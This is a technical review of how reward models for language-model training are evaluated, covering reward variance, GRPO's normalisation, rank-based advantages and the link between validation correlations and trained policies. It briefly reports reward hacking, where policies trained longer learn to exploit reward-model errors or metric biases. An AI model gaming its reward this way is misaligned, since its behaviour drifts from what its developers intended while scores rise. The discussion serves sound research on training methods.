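In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt. If V is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. A low variance makes the gradient small and, as they prove, keeps it from growing quickly during training.

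The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own scores, however accurate the reward model is. Accuracy here means pairwise accuracy, which, like rho, ignores the spread of the scores.

Their second theorem shows that, for a simple policy with one logit per answer, a very inaccurate reward model can train the policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. Suppose a reward model scores the best of five answers far above the rest but reverses the order of the other four. It ranks four of the ten pairs correctly and has a rho of 0. Training is still fast if the policy already gives the best answer fairly often, because it only has to learn to give that answer more often. Training with a reward model that has a rho of 1.0 but a tiny reward variance can take arbitrarily long.

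Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might give widely different scores to the answers in a benchmark but nearly equal scores to everything a particular language model writes. To find out whether a reward is suitable for training that model, a tester therefore has to measure the spread of scores on the model's own answers.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from other sources. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together but in the same order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

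| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on Pythia's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the Pearson correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83. The correlation with that gain was −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's answers and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy.

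The correlations come from only six reward models, and one was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, which helps to explain the negative correlation with accuracy. The Spearman correlation for variance is 0.71, which isn't statistically significant with six models. The less accurate models' early lead also didn't necessarily last. With longer training, the true reward they produced levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy learned to exploit their errors, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

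High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it raised its scores the most, but the true reward didn't rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate.

Razin and colleagues leave open how to increase reward variance. In preliminary runs, they multiplied the scores by a constant, and the pattern of results didn't change. Scaling can't help much when a reward model separates answers well in general but barely separates the answers the policy gives.

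### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models, rescales the scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers and gives each one an *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. Both reward lists above have advantages of −1, 0 and 1, so the nearly constant reward trains as strongly as the other one.

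Small differences in score cause trouble when they are noise. Suppose a reward model scores four equally good answers as 0.700, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.701. The mean is 0.70025 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the first three answers get an advantage of −0.5 and the last gets 1.5. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for three wrong answers and one right one, would give the same advantages. If the extra 0.001 had gone to a different answer, that answer would have got the 1.5 instead. Such errors cancel on average, but each one causes a full-sized update.

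Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe this with a simple model. Each score is a true value f plus noise with variance τ², so the variance within a group is about Var(f) + τ². After the division, every group contributes the same total variance to the update, and the noise makes up a share of

τ² / (Var(f) + τ²).

If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to the rewards, it accounts for 0.01% of the variance in a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and 99% in a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.001. GRPO gives both groups equal weight because it divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. Without this division, the second group's advantages would be about 100 times smaller than the first's.

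A systematic error doesn't cancel out. If the score is 0.7 plus 0.001 per word, GRPO pushes the policy towards longer answers on every prompt. People may have preferred the longer answers in the test set, but training can produce answers far longer than any in that set.

Many programs add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This also suppresses the smallest differences. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the five scores around 0.7 that differ in the twelfth decimal place have advantages of at most 0.000002. But this ε barely changes the advantages when the scores have a spread of 0.001, and as with any fixed variance cutoff, its effect depends on the scale of the scores.

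The usual argument for the division is that it stabilizes training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that dividing makes the gradient less variable by reducing the influence of prompts whose scores vary widely and increasing that of prompts whose scores vary little.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation seems reasonable when an automatic checker marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0), because even the smallest possible disagreement is large. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training language models to make recommendations, calculates that the standard deviation lies between 0.354 and 0.535 in a group of eight answers that includes both right and wrong ones. The division can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by at most a factor of 1.51. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO's update for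 such rewards remains proportional to the group's standard deviation even after the division. With finely graded scores, the standard deviation has no such minimum.

### Removing or guarding the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with scores from a learned reward model and eight answers per prompt. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers in the first two rows.

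| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Win rate on ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as the paper's model of the noise predicts. The evidence for removing it is suggestive, but it comes from one training run per method, and the uncertainty ranges for creative writing overlap slightly. Without the division, the paper's own method, which also rewards diversity, scored 0.9 points lower on creative writing but improved on the other measures.

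*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also trains without the division, for a different reason. With two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores, so GRPO learns from order alone. In larger groups with a bonus for diversity, the division changed the final balance between answers by up to 0.19.

Another approach is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. *Many Right Answers* shows that a group's influence then depends on its share of the batch's variance. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, the four answers scored 0.700, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.701 have advantages of only −0.0005 for the first three and 0.0015 for the last. But if the reward model is nearly constant on every prompt, the batch's standard deviation is tiny too, and dividing by it scales the noise back up to full size.

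A developer can also leave out prompts whose scores barely vary. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) rank the prompts by reward variance at each step and keep the highest-ranked ones that together make up a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. They do this partly because the KL penalty is equally strong on every prompt, so it dominates where the scores give little signal. They argue that this pushes a model towards generic reasoning that hardly depends on the question.

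With GRPO, filtering raised the best success rate on three of four tasks, by 1.2 to 9.0 percentage points, and lowered it by 3.0 points on the fourth. In a separate test, the prompts were divided into quarters by reward variance, and training used one quarter at a time. The higher the variance, the better the trained model performed.

Variance is less useful for filtering, however, when it comes from luck. One of the tasks, FrozenLake, is a grid world with slippery ice. Filtering helped when up to half of the randomness was switched on. It gave almost no advantage at 80% or more, because a high score then often meant only that the agent had slipped in the right direction.

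### Training on ranks alone

If order is what reward models get right, a developer can discard the sizes of the scores during training too. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, do this by replacing GRPO's advantage with

Aᵢ = 2 − 4(rank − 1)/(G − 1),

where G is the number of answers in the group and the best answer has rank 1. Four answers always get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.

In a comparison with GRPO on tasks such as summarisation and chat, using three language models, training on ranks led to higher reward-model scores throughout. A language model acting as judge also preferred the resulting answers at most stages. On summaries, the largest model trained on ranks matched GRPO's final validation score after 100 steps. At that point, the judge preferred the rank-trained model's answers 52% of the time, so the quality was about equal.

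This is the defenders' best evidence, since training on order alone equalled or beat training on reward sizes. But the method may learn faster partly because it takes larger steps. With eight answers per prompt, its squared advantages average 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, which is roughly like raising the learning rate by 30%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has larger gradients and moves away from the starting policy faster.

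Ranking also removes the last protection against near-constant scores. The four answers scored around 0.700 would get advantages from 2 to −2, and so would answers that differ only in the twelfth decimal place, because the formula has no ε. The formula also gives every answer a separate rank, so if the code breaks ties by position, even four identical scores would produce strong updates, whereas GRPO would leave the policy unchanged.

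*From Absolute to Relative* (2026), which also builds rewards from ranks, raises the further objection that a correct answer can get a negative advantage because the other answers in its group are even better. The paper's hybrid method therefore keeps the right-or-wrong score and lets the rank adjust it only within a limit.

### How well validation scores predict the trained policy

These arguments concern particular mechanisms. Whether reward models with higher rank correlations produce better policies in practice is a separate question. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model served in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the true reward gained by optimizing a policy against the imperfect model, as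 a fraction of the gain from optimizing against the true one.

They used each reward model for best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, and for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older policy gradient method. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each validation measure and the policy's result. The first row uses two answers per prompt and the others use five.

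| Validation measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two answers | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pearson's coefficient | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Chatterjee's xi | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

All the correlation coefficients predicted the result about equally well, with differences within the margin of error. Pearson's coefficient, which uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, was no better than rho. This seems to favour the defenders, but it is weak evidence about nearly constant rewards, because the ten reward models started from the same language model and used the same training method, so their scores probably had similar spreads. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

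The study is dated, since both the policy and the reward models were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and PPO ran without a KL penalty. Later tests have given mixed results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on its benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-n results and give a useful signal for PPO. However, PPO could do significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so choosing the top reward model on the benchmark doesn't guarantee a good policy. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model depends on the policy, although reward variance may not be the cause.

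One part of RewardBench 2 tests more than order, using questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model has to score all the correct answers above all the wrong ones, and it gets further credit if the gap between the two sets exceeds the spread among the correct answers. This can detect a strong arbitrary preference for "red" over "green", but not nearly constant scores, because dividing every score by a trillion doesn't change whether the gap exceeds the spread.

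*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons before judging. Their accuracy at choosing the better answer was only weakly related to the performance of policies trained with them. On one benchmark, a score that also accounted for the reasons had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with that performance.

The correlations in *Personalized RewardBench* are weaker still. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-n results and 0.37 with their ranking by PPO results, the highest among the three benchmarks it compared. The published coefficients are consistent with a sample of only six reward models, too few to distinguish correlations this small from zero.

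### Reward distances that compare gaps

Wen and colleagues cite two measures, EPIC (Gleave and colleagues, 2021) and STARC (Skalse and colleagues, 2024), that compare reward functions directly and use more than the order of the rewards. EPIC removes differences due to potential-based shaping, computes Pearson's coefficient r between the two sets of adjusted rewards, and converts r into a distance, √((1 − r)/2). STARC is a family of distances that also remove shaping, then divide each reward function by a measure of its size and compare the results.

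Suppose the true rewards for three answers are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model gives 0, 0.01 and 1. Spearman's rho is 1.0, but Pearson's coefficient is 0.87, so the last step of EPIC gives a distance of about 0.25. The distance is above zero because the reward model scores the middle answer almost as low as the worst one.

Neither measure detects a reward that is nearly constant, because both are designed to ignore scale. The distance between [0, 0.5, 1] and [0.700, 0.701, 0.702] is zero. This is correct for a theory about which policy is best, since both rewards score the same answer highest, but it doesn't show how long training takes or how much noise the scores contain.

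These distances come with mathematical bounds on how much true reward a policy can lose, and rho has no such bounds. Their main drawback is that the tester has to know the true reward. This is often possible in a simulated task, but with human preferences the true reward is what the reward model is meant to estimate. EPIC's result also depends on which states and actions the tester chooses to compare.

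### The use decides how much order is worth

The case for relying on order alone is strong for best-of-n selection. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for it. With either of the two rewards at the start of this section, the system returns the third answer, and the selection involves no gradient or KL penalty. Noise also does less harm than in training, because if the scores are pure noise, best-of-n returns an average answer and leaves the policy unchanged.

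Part of this answer also applies to training with methods such as GRPO and GOPO, because they keep a small spread in scores from weakening the training signal. Critics object that these methods also enlarge errors in those scores.

A similar distinction applies to metrics. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, although their researchers rarely cite each other. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. On hard English-to-Chinese examples, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, it did worse than GPT-4o, at 59% compared with 77%.

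A function that works as a metric may fail as a reward. Early researchers trained text generators on metrics that count words shared with a reference text, and the generators learned to produce clumsy text with high scores. A small bias towards certain words may hardly matter when a function only measures finished texts, but training pushes the generator towards texts that exploit that bias.

Whether the right order is enough therefore depends on what a developer does with the scores and whether the small differences between them reflect quality. An experiment could test these two factors separately. Researchers would make copies of a known reward that keep the same order but have standard deviations of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Some copies would shrink all the differences between scores by the same factor. Others would shrink only the differences among answers that the policy often gives,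 which multiplying by a constant can't undo. Researchers would then add scoring noise of 0 or 0.01 to each copy and use it for best-of-n, training on raw scores, GRPO and training on ranks. Each training method would need its own tuned learning rate and KL penalty, so that the effect of larger steps isn't mistaken for that of a better signal.

Razin and colleagues have run part of this experiment, using noiseless squeezed scores and a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If GRPO and rank training did equally well on all the noiseless copies, the right order would be enough for those methods, and slow learning would be a problem only when training on raw scores. The noisy copies with the smallest spread would show whether a nearly constant reward does harm or just fails to help. Best-of-n should pick answers of about average quality, while GRPO might leave the policy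 worse than before training.
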